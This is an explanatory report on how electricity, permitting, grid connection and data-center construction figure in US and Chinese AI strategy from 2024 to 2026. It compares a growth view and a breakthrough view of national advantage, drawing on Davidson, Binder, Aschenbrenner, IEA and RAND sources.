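# Energy, permitting and data-center construction as national strategy for AI, 2024–2026

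## Two expectations about how AI makes a country powerful

Between 2024 and 2026, the governments of the United States and China came to treat power plants, transmission lines and data centers as part of their national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that train and run AI models want more data centers, which are buildings full of computers, than power grids can readily supply with electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) that the capital spending of five technology companies, most of it on data centers, now exceeds global investment in producing oil and natural gas. Data centers' demand for electricity grew by almost 20% in 2025.

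People who favor this construction on strategic grounds usually argue that it will keep their country ahead of its rivals. There are two common views of what the country would be ahead in and how that lead would turn into power, and they support different policies.

The *growth view* holds that AI gives a country an advantage by speeding up economic and industrial growth, so the country's total capacity determines how powerful it becomes. AI does work that people used to do, the country spends the extra output on more chips, power plants and robots, and these do still more work. How many copies of its best model a country can run, and how many factories and laboratories can use them, then matters more than what that model can do in a given year. A government that holds this view tries to make building cheaper and faster across the whole economy, and it can wait years for the result. Tom Davidson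 considers the extreme case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which examines whether one economy could come to outweigh all the others without a war.

The *breakthrough view* expects the advantage to come from being the first to have a particular weapon or frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time). In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Jim Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee about one such weapon, an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefenses that its owner could strike first and disable the enemy's means of striking back. Even a short lead would be very valuable if its holder could use it before anyone caught up. A government that holds this view gathers chips and researchers in a few guarded places, moves quickly, and tries to slow its rivals down. Some supporters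 of this view have proposed a state program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

The history of earlier technologies mostly favors the growth view. Mitre, of the research organization RAND, told the same senators that countries have gained more from adopting a new military technology well than from inventing it first. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, that economic strength has often shifted the balance of power more than any particular weapon. One of their examples is the marine chronometer. Its makers wanted to help merchant ships find their longitude, but it also gave European navies the reach to attack countries that had been safe from them.

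Critics of the breakthrough view also doubt that a lead would last. Drexel's *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) and the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* both point out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. The Asia Society piece puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months.

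This is decent evidence against a long monopoly, but it does not rule out the breakthrough view. Four years is a long time to be the only country with a weapon, and a small gap between two steadily improving models is weak evidence about what would happen if capability jumped. Pruet and colleagues treat this as the open question. If AI improves gradually as a country adds resources, a rival that is slightly behind stays slightly behind and can tolerate that. If capability rises abruptly past some threshold, a small lead could be decisive, and the trailing country has more reason to attack before the leader reaches it. They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary ability in a narrow field such as hacking. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* adds that countries such as India and Japan hope spreading AI through their economies will count for as much as inventing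 it, but they may never catch up if advanced models can speed up the development of their successors.

Many writers hold parts of both views. Mitre's list of problems for the Pentagon includes both "wonder weapons" and slower "systemic shifts". Pat Fitch, a deputy director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that getting there first mattered most. But the prize Fitch described, fusion power on the grid or a $500 electric car with which a country "can own the economy of the world", is a breakthrough that pays off through growth. Drexel's account of "breakaway tech dominance" also mixes the two views, since its leading historical example is Britain's industrial revolution, in which looms and steam engines spread over decades.

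The phrase *decisive strategic advantage* also fits both expectations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others, and a country might gain one through military power or by outgrowing every other economy.

Other writers make roughly the same distinction in different terms. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that American security circles are preparing for a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI at or above human level across a wide range of mental tasks) when the real contest is a "diffusion marathon", a long race to spread the technology. Webster's *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025) adds a third camp, the skeptics, who compare AI to the dot-com bubble. If the skeptics are right, much of the construction is a waste of money, whichever of the other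 two views is used to justify it.

### From fuel to AI output

Both views depend on the same physical chain. A power plant turns fuel, sunlight, wind or falling water into electricity. Transformers raise the voltage so that transmission lines can carry the power long distances with little loss, and a substation near the data center lowers it. Inside the data center, the electricity runs the chips and their cooling, networking and other equipment. The chips do the arithmetic that trains a model or produces its answers to users, which can be text, computer code, designs, or instructions for a machine. People in the field call the available computing power *compute*.

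Every step from generating power to using AI can face a bottleneck. A gas plant needs a turbine, and few companies make them. Orders for turbines to power data centers rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. A solar farm produces nothing at night, so a data center that depends on one also needs batteries or a second source. A transmission line needs the consent of landowners and officials along its whole route, and a substation needs transformers, which are scarce. A data-center developer must find land, local approval and skilled workers. Chip makers are short of high-end memory and of capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Finally, AI output is no use to an organization that cannot absorb it. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, compared a military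 in that position to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

The equipment waits below come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on the International Energy Agency's 2026 findings, and the construction times come from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper.

| Link in the chain | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Gas turbine (wait for delivery) | 5 years |
| New power plant (construction) | 2–15 years, depending on type |
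| New transmission line (construction) | 4–8 years |
| Transformer (wait for delivery) | 2–3 years |
| Data center (construction) | 1–3 years |
| High-end memory (wait for delivery) | 1–2 years |

A company can finish a data center years before the power line meant to supply it. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, is based on the premise that electricity is now the tightest limit on American computing. Its central concept is "speed-to-power", a measure of how fast a planned data center can get electricity.

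Developers can avoid the wait by putting generators on the data center's own site. They have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site generation but have only 5.6 under construction, nearly all of it in the United States, and the IEA is unenthusiastic about the idea. A site that makes its own power costs more because it needs spare capacity in case a generator fails, and it may run short of fuel. If the generators are gas turbines, the developer also has to wait for those.

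A *gigawatt* (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which energy is produced or used. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A *terawatt-hour* (TWh) is a unit of energy equal to one billion kilowatt-hours. Power multiplied by time gives energy, so a data center that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

Equal ratings in gigawatts do not always mean equal energy over a year. A 1 GW solar farm that averages a quarter of its rating delivers only about 2.2 TWh a year, so matching that data center's annual use would take four such farms, plus storage to supply it at night.

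The research group Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW, or roughly 263 TWh over a year at full power. The group multiplied the chips' own rated power, about 12 GW, by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. Epoch AI found in *AI energy use* that the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every 10 months.

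### Permits and grid connections

Delays in grid connections and delays in other approvals are different problems, and fixing one may do nothing for the other, but public debate often conflates them. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the mass of new projects is straining planning systems and holding up both.

*Permitting* means the government reviews and approvals that a project needs before construction may begin. A county may have to approve the land use, and a state may have to approve the emissions from the turbines. If a federal agency must make a decision about the project, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires it to study the environmental effects first.

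*Grid connection* means the studies, agreements and equipment that a power plant or large user needs before it can join the electricity network. A new plant might overload nearby lines, so the grid operator studies the effect, identifies the upgrades the network needs, and assigns their cost. The developer and the grid operator then sign an interconnection agreement, without which the plant cannot connect. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025), an annual survey by a US national laboratory, tracks the "interconnection queues", the lists of projects going through this process.

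The American queues to connect to the grid are long but have begun to shrink. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the laboratory's July 2026 findings, 2,061 GW of power plants and storage are waiting, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. The typical project that signed an agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years for it, and the typical wait until a plant ran was more than five years. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a shorter wait for plants that started up in the first half of 2026, with a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5.

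However, queues also shrink when developers withdraw their requests, which adds no power plants. They withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025 alone. Only 13% of the capacity that entered the queues between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025.

The queue figures also show that permitting and grid connection are largely separate obstacles. About 536 GW of the waiting capacity has a draft or signed connection agreement but is not yet running, and developers abandon more than 40% of projects after signing. Some projects lack a land-use permit, a buyer for the power, a turbine or a loan. Other projects have every permit but are still waiting for the grid operator's study. The two obstacles overlap in one case, when the study concludes that a plant needs a new transmission line. That line needs its own permits, so faster permitting would speed up the connection.

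Large users face a similar process, under rules not written for gigawatt data centers. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, found that the major grid operators' rules for connecting large users appeared inadequate for data centers (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). The operators filed proposed replacements on November 16. PJM, which runs the grid from the mid-Atlantic coast into the Midwest, wants to study new power plants and new large users together in one year-long review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

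### Telling the two views apart in practice

To judge which view a measure serves, it helps to ask what reason policymakers gave for it, whether it would also make sense on the other view, and whether it has features that only one of the views would recommend.

Official reasons are easy to find but not always reliable, since a president speaks to voters and a company that wants a permit speaks to officials. The vocabulary in American documents can now mislead too. In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of September 29, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". To most AI researchers, superintelligence means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds, which is the kind of system the breakthrough view concerns. But the order keeps the definition of AI already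 in US law, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, so a federal plan for "Super Intelligence" infrastructure may concern ordinary software. Usage is also inconsistent. The Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects on one of its lists still had "AI" in their names.

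Much of the apparent evidence for one expectation also fits the other. A government that wants one unbeatable model needs several gigawatts quickly, while one that wants general growth needs those gigawatts too, and many more later. Either would build a new gas plant beside a data center in Texas, so the plant is very little evidence of what anyone expects.

A few secret, heavily guarded sites suggest the breakthrough view, while capacity spread over many regions and open to many users suggests the growth view. A government that puts its money into transmission lines that will open in eight years is probably planning for decades, since such lines would come too late to help win a race expected to end in two. It also matters whether the money goes to training models or to the factories and robots that would use them.

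Pruet and colleagues propose two statistics that capture much of this difference. "National Inference Compute" would measure how much AI output of a given quality a country can sustain, which is what matters for growth. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would measure how long a government needs to redirect the country's computers to a national purpose in an emergency. A country whose computing is plentiful but scattered among private owners could do well on the first and badly on the second.

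A policy can fit one of these expectations without having been adopted because of it. In 2023, FERC adopted major reforms to the process for connecting power plants to the grid, and anyone who expects AI to reward industrial scale would approve of them. But the backlog they were meant to clear had been building since the 2010s, and the case for clearing it included reliable supply and affordable bills. Legislators also vote for power plants to bring jobs to their districts, and companies lobby for them to make money.

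## The argument that one country could outgrow the rest

Most people who hold the growth view expect AI to make the leading country richer than its rivals by some margin. In August 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought asked whether that margin could keep growing until one country produced more than 99% of the world's output, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage without a war. He calls the argument speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative. It still deserves a close look because he spells out premises that most advocates of building leave unstated, and each points to a different policy.

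### Why an early lead might widen

Modern economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. Two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size, so if the American economy is eight times as large as the British one today, it would still be eight times as large in a century.

The limited supply of workers has helped hold growth to that pace. A company that buys a second machine also needs a second worker to run it, and nobody can manufacture workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to use them. AI that could do all mental work, together with robots that could do all physical work, would remove this limit. The growth view's loop, in which extra output pays for machines that do more work, could then continue without more workers. Davidson expects this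 loop to cause *superexponential growth*, in which the growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

Davidson illustrates the idea with an equation:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

A country's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so a bigger economy grows faster. Here k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth, Y0 is the country's starting output, and t is the number of years elapsed.

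Suppose k is 0.001 a year and two economies start at 30 and 20. At first the larger one grows by 3% a year and the smaller one by 2%. After 30 years the larger economy has reached 30/(1 − 0.9) = 300 and the smaller one 20/(1 − 0.6) = 50. The larger economy's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86%, and it is growing by 30% a year while the smaller one grows by 5%. Three years later its share is 98%. A few months after that the equation gives infinite output, so it can describe growth only for a limited time.

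In this example, the smaller economy follows the same path about 17 years behind. The delay stays constant, but 17 years of growth multiplies output by a larger factor as growth speeds up. Davidson makes the same point about a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At 3% growth, the leader is 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

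### Objections and replies

The equation treats each country as if it relied entirely on its own output. When countries trade freely, their bloc grows more like a single economy. If the economy of 20 joined a third country of the same size, their combined output would start at 40 against 30 and reach 1,000 against 107 after 24 years. A country can therefore outgrow the rest only if it has more than half of the world's output or belongs to a bloc that does.

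The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson thinks it could pass half by leading in AI, and notes that Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. A similar rise relative to everyone else would give the United States about 70% of world output, or give China two thirds. This is weak support, since Britain took four centuries, started from 1% and ended with only 8%. A bloc of countries could more plausibly hold a majority. Davidson counts the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia as already producing over half of world output. But the shares Davidson lists add up to only 50.5%, so this bloc would lose its majority if Canada left.

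A second problem is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson thinks a leader might cut itself off anyway. If a break in trade reduced every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of world output and could still outgrow the others. Because it could survive a break, it might also negotiate better terms or withdraw from trade gradually. However, the example assumes that every country loses the same proportion of its output. A leader that imported its chips and exported mainly AI services might lose more than its customers, especially if they could switch to a rival's models.

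Davidson finds *technological diffusion*, the spread of technology by trade, copying or theft, the hardest objection to answer. The leading country has to make discoveries that the countries behind it can copy. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time, which made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

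Ordinary business would spread the technology further. An American AI company could earn a great deal by selling its models to firms that already have factories and workers, and most of those firms are abroad. In Davidson's example, German workers follow instructions from American AI to build advanced robots in existing German factories. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany. The sale makes both companies richer, but Germany also learns how to make the new products. The American company has no reason to care about that. Its government might, but blocking the sale would reduce national income.

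The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal parties can band together and leave 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Parties who foresee this may refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson's two favorite replies are that a shared ideology, such as democracy, could hold a bloc together, and that a national government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. The second reply does not apply to an international bloc, which has no such government and which Davidson considers the most likely case.

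Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. That effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that took power in a coup might also attempt it. Davidson is unsure whether diffusion would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

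Davidson deliberately sets aside military responses, which is a large omission in an argument about domination. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. A country that saw itself falling behind could also attack while it still had a chance. A large enough economic lead might eventually produce technology that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces, but then the decisive step would be a weapon, as proponents of the breakthrough view expect.

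Davidson also considers resources in space, mainly as a way to make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If each country claimed the rest in proportion to the size of its economy, their relative positions would not change. A country with 90% of world output would normally lose its lead once it reached the limits of technology and others caught up, but it could prevent this by claiming 90% of the solar system before then. Space would increase a country's share only if a modest lead let it claim nearly everything, and Davidson leaves open whether it would. A later Forethought podcast discusses possible advantages of arriving first, including access to scarce orbital slots and more chances to improve designs through practice.

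### How fast factories and robots could double

For the leader's share to pass 99%, output would eventually have to double every couple of years. Forethought's researchers use the term *industrial explosion* for the rapid physical growth that could follow once machines can do all physical work. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill divide it into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories build more of themselves without people, and finally machines build things with atomic precision. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, the stock of machines and buildings would double in about a year, and he thinks doubling in weeks may be possible at the limits of technology.

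Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar one-year figure from US government statistics in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the steel and electricity that go into a dollar's worth of cars. Other tables record how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. From these, Binder calculated the fastest the economy could copy itself if robots did all the work and everything it made was reinvested. Economists call this maximum the von Neumann growth rate.

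Suppose, for example, that an economy makes only machines, and that $1 of machines produces $1 of output a year. Of that output, 30 cents is used up as parts and 10 cents replaces machines that wear out, which leaves 60 cents to add to the stock. If each new machine starts work at once, the stock grows at a rate of 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months.

Binder's full calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds complications one at a time, so each row below includes those in the rows above it. The figures assume that factories run around the clock except for normal maintenance.

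| Assumption added | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.0 years |
| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots makes little difference to the growth rate, because a $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labor around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's central estimate for the maximum growth rate is a doubling time of four to eight months, assuming producers also adapt their methods to an economy without workers.

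These figures describe an economy already organized to reproduce itself, which today's economies are not. Machinery would have to rise from about 1% of American output to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. Binder expects this transition to take several years. Electricity would be one of the slower parts because power plants require so much capital. Generation would take about four years to double, and two more to double again. In the calculation without construction delays or consumption, the economy doubles in under 11 months on fossil fuels, but in about a year and a half on solar or nuclear power. The solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed was too little when a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected.

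Parts shortages could also slow the start. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, robot production now doubles about every three years. The supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gear used in robot joints, currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, 30 times present output. Another reader argued that the most advanced chips would be the main constraint. Binder replied that chip-making is too small a part of the economy's capital to hold back the rest, but had not studied the question in detail. The reply is not fully convincing because a cheap part can still stop production if nothing can replace it.

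Even if Binder is right, doubling every year is not enough to support Davidson's conclusion. Binder holds technology fixed, so growth is very fast but still exponential. A country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's production, and ten years later it would still have four times as much. It would pull further ahead only if its growth kept accelerating or it reinvested more than its rival. If two countries started out equal and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the other's output after two years. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in this kind of growth, and whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial race.

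Speed also determines whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month lead over its rivals in AI. It would have to double its capital every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson considers this plausible but unlikely.

### Could rivals copy fast enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Davidson that ordinary copying would be much too slow. Engineers need months or years to reverse-engineer a new product and set up their own production. If the leader's AI made progress 100 times faster than today, human engineers elsewhere would not speed up to match. A country two years behind the leader has an economy about 6% smaller when growth is 3% a year, but only a quarter as large when output doubles every year.

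Kokotajlo also expects leaks to become rare, because AI systems rather than employees would hold the important secrets. Even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson answered that the imitators would have AI too. A German company might rent an American model or use a slightly older Chinese one. AI that speeds up invention should also speed up copying, since a copier begins with more clues. Kokotajlo thinks a model six months behind would be of little use if AI were rapidly improving itself. Their disagreement is mostly about timing. Other countries can get equally good AI in time to compete if rapid software improvement ends with years of factory-building still ahead, but probably not if the two overlap. Kokotajlo's version is close to the breakthrough view, because the decisive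 lead is a few months at the frontier of AI and the factories come afterwards.

RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma modeled these forces mathematically in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). In the model, a leading bloc and a following bloc differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, experience from that use improves the AI, and the extra income pays for hardware. Diffusion counteracts this feedback. Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with random values for the unknown quantities. The blocs converged in slightly more than 20% of runs whether the leader's initial advantage lasted three months or two years, though a longer advantage made extreme gaps more common.

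The 20% depends on the range of settings Sytsma chose and does not estimate how likely convergence is. One setting determines whether a technology lead reinforces itself. Sytsma drew its value evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs assumed a self-reinforcing lead. Of the runs in which the leader became 100 times richer within 20 years, 96% included that assumption. In nearly all of the remaining 4%, the leader did so by reinvesting its income in hardware. This is some evidence that a country could outgrow a rival by accumulating hardware alone, but that outcome was rare even in a model that assumes AI can fully replace human labor.

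### Why most economists expect less

Most economists do not expect growth to accelerate much. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run companies and robots can do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was 3.5%, with a typical range of 1% to 7%. Some pointed out that power plants, data centers and robotic factories take years to build. Others noted that electrification and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity.

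Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, attributes slow growth to "weak links", the slowest tasks in a chain of production, which hold up the others. For example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will speed up only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

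In a simple version of this model, if AI makes a share *s* of the economy's tasks free and unlimited, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinite software would raise output by only about 2%. Automating half of the economy would double output, and automating 95% would multiply it by 20.

Binder uses similar arithmetic to argue for fast growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 could all do the remaining one. The two sides therefore disagree less about economics than about how much work AI will take over and how soon. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate even if research were not automated.

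The forecasts differ widely as a result. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) fits the weak-links idea to American data. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that they project output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth that may be detectable only after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post whose author expects at least 30%. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares forecasts ranging from an extra 0.12% a year, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to the 30% or more that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks possible by 2030.

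The slow forecasts are reasonable if machines remain unable to do important physical and mental tasks for decades. They are less plausible if robots can do nearly all industrial work, because that would remove the shortage of workers that has limited industrial growth so far.

### What the growth view tells a government to do

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House asked whether AI could open a lasting gap between rich countries and the rest, as the Industrial Revolution did. Davidson's argument implies a policy program, though Davidson does not set it out in full. Each measure depends on a particular premise of the argument.

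| Policy | Premise behind it |
|---|---|
| Abundant power | Electricity limits how quickly a country can turn output into more machine labor |
| Fast construction | Growth compounds, so delays become more costly as it speeds up |
| Robots | AI can replace physical as well as mental labor |
| Domestic supply chains | The leader may need to survive a break in trade |
| A large trading bloc | Trading partners grow together, so the winning side needs over half of world output |
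| Limits on diffusion | Rivals could otherwise copy fast enough to catch up, and governments can stop them |

Even if the economists are right and growth stays near 3%, power, faster construction and robots would still lower costs and raise output, although perhaps not by much. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected $120 billion a year in federal spending on AI research and infrastructure to raise growth by 0.2 percentage points by 2030, about the same as they expected from a job-retraining program. A government that builds power plants or subsidizes robots may therefore not be trying to outgrow the rest of the world.

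A country in a large trading bloc would be safer from a breakdown in trade if it duplicated its allies' chip and machinery industries at home, but it would give up some of the gains that make the bloc grow quickly. Its allies may also wonder whether it plans to leave them behind. The bloc could instead divide the work among its members and aim to be self-sufficient as a group, but they would have to trust one another for as long as the strategy lasted.

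Limits on diffusion are the hardest of these measures to justify unless one expects growth to accelerate. The leader loses sales immediately, and at today's growth rates it gains very little from delaying a rival by two years. The limits would have to cover robots, industrial designs and AI services as well as chips, because a rival could learn from any of them. If Kokotajlo is right that copying is too slow to matter, the leader would lose those sales for very little benefit.

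## Strategies built around reaching one model first

*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is probably the best-known case for treating AI as a race to a single model. A surprising amount of it concerns gas wells, turbines and permits. Aschenbrenner wants new power plants as much as anyone who holds the growth view, but he wants them to secure a lead in that race.

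### The trillion-dollar cluster

A cluster is a large group of chips wired together to train one model. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner started from the cluster used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, and assumed that the largest cluster would keep growing about threefold a year. He assumed each chip would need roughly one kilowatt, including its share of cooling and networking.

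| Year | Cost of the largest cluster | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $500 million | 10 megawatts | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | Billions | 100 megawatts | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | Tens of billions | 1 GW | A large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium-sized US state |
| 2030 | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity |

Aschenbrenner's projected 2030 cluster would use 876 TWh a year, about a fifth of the roughly 4,250 TWh the United States generates. He expected companies to need more chips on top of that to serve their customers, and his rough total for all the world's AI in 2030 equals current American generation.

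Epoch AI found that the record capacity of a single data center doubles every 10 months. At that rate, each tenfold increase would take nearly three years instead of two, and a company with a 1 GW site in 2026 would reach 100 GW around 2032.

Aschenbrenner proposed natural gas as the fuel. The shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough to generate almost 150 GW with ordinary generators, or 250 GW with combined-cycle plants, which also make electricity from a gas turbine's waste heat. He estimated that the largest cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in 10 months. His figure for each well's output implies about 1,440 wells with combined-cycle plants or 2,400 with ordinary generators, but the same rigs could still drill that many in one to two years.

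Aschenbrenner expected the turbines to be harder, though he thought companies could build combined-cycle plants in about two years, for about $100 billion in total. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a look back at the forecasts, Dubach credits him with saying early that power would limit AI more than chips would. Dubach also reports that the wait for the largest turbines has reached six years. A buyer facing that wait today would get a turbine at the end of 2032, well after Aschenbrenner thinks the race will be over.

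He called the barriers to building in the United States "entirely self-made", and blamed climate pledges as well as regulation. He wanted exemptions from NEPA, federal approval of transmission lines, federal land for construction, and authority to override utility regulations. He thought that if the country refused to burn more gas, looser rules could at least allow large solar, battery, geothermal and small nuclear projects. Someone who holds the growth view could support all of these proposals.

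The two views differ more over where the data centers should go. Middle Eastern governments were offering AI companies cheap power and money, and Aschenbrenner thought accepting would be a grave mistake. A host government could seize the machines or copy the model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run it. He compared a chip factory abroad to a foreign uranium deposit, and a data center abroad to nuclear weapons kept in another country. He was therefore content to leave much chip-making to Japan and South Korea, but wanted the data centers in the United States or a close democratic ally.

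Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, would probably be enough to reach AGI. He estimated that a cluster of that price would need about 10 GW, a tenth of the power for his trillion-dollar cluster. The larger cluster would train and run superintelligence, or serve as a reserve in case AGI proved harder than expected. Even in this plan, the winner would still need a great deal of capacity after reaching AGI.

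### The government project and the growth that follows

Aschenbrenner did not expect private companies to stay in charge. In *The Project*, he predicted that the leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. The companies might remain private in form, since he compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. As of December 2026, the labs are still separate competitors, though his deadline has not passed.

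His main reason was security. He thought no company could keep a model's weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service without government help, and that a stolen model would wipe out the lead the construction was meant to produce. He also objected to a chief executive having sole command of what he expected to be the world's most powerful weapon. He presented the project mainly as a forecast, but he also called it the only sane option.

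In his chapter on international competition, Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War as a model for how much a lead in AI could matter. The American-led coalition, 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology, destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner reasoned that if superintelligence could do decades of military research in a few years, a lead of one to three years might produce an equally lopsided result.

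The problem with the comparison is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argued that better sensors could find hidden submarines and missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and missile defenses could stop whatever was left. He did not estimate how reliable these systems would have to be, though an attacker who missed even a few submarines could lose several cities.

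In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he also predicted that AI researchers would solve the remaining problems in robotics, and that robots would then build factories that made more robots. He thought the economy might then double several times in a single year, and that the need for robots would delay this growth by a few years at most.

Davidson models whether a large economy can pull away from the others. Aschenbrenner's account starts with a few months' lead in software, and the factories follow from that lead. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives the same order, with physical expansion starting later and moving more slowly than the improvement in AI. A government that accepted this order would first build power for its best training cluster and delay the robot factories until the AI trained there could design them.

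A critic in the magazine *Nautilus* objected that no country can expand one advanced product by itself. Robot factories need mines, and the mines need machines from other factories, so the whole world economy would have to change. By Binder's input-output calculations, which include most of those suppliers, the economy could still double in about a year, but only after several years of reorganization, so the objection weakens Aschenbrenner's predicted timing more than his predicted outcome.

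### A commission asks for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The proposal is the first of 32 in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commissioners approved their 2024 report unanimously, according to the *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024).

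The recommendation defines its goal, AGI, loosely. It describes AGI as matching or exceeding people in every kind of mental work, then adds that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Most researchers would call a system that met the second description superintelligence. The distinction matters for construction because Aschenbrenner's power estimates for the two differ by a factor of about ten.

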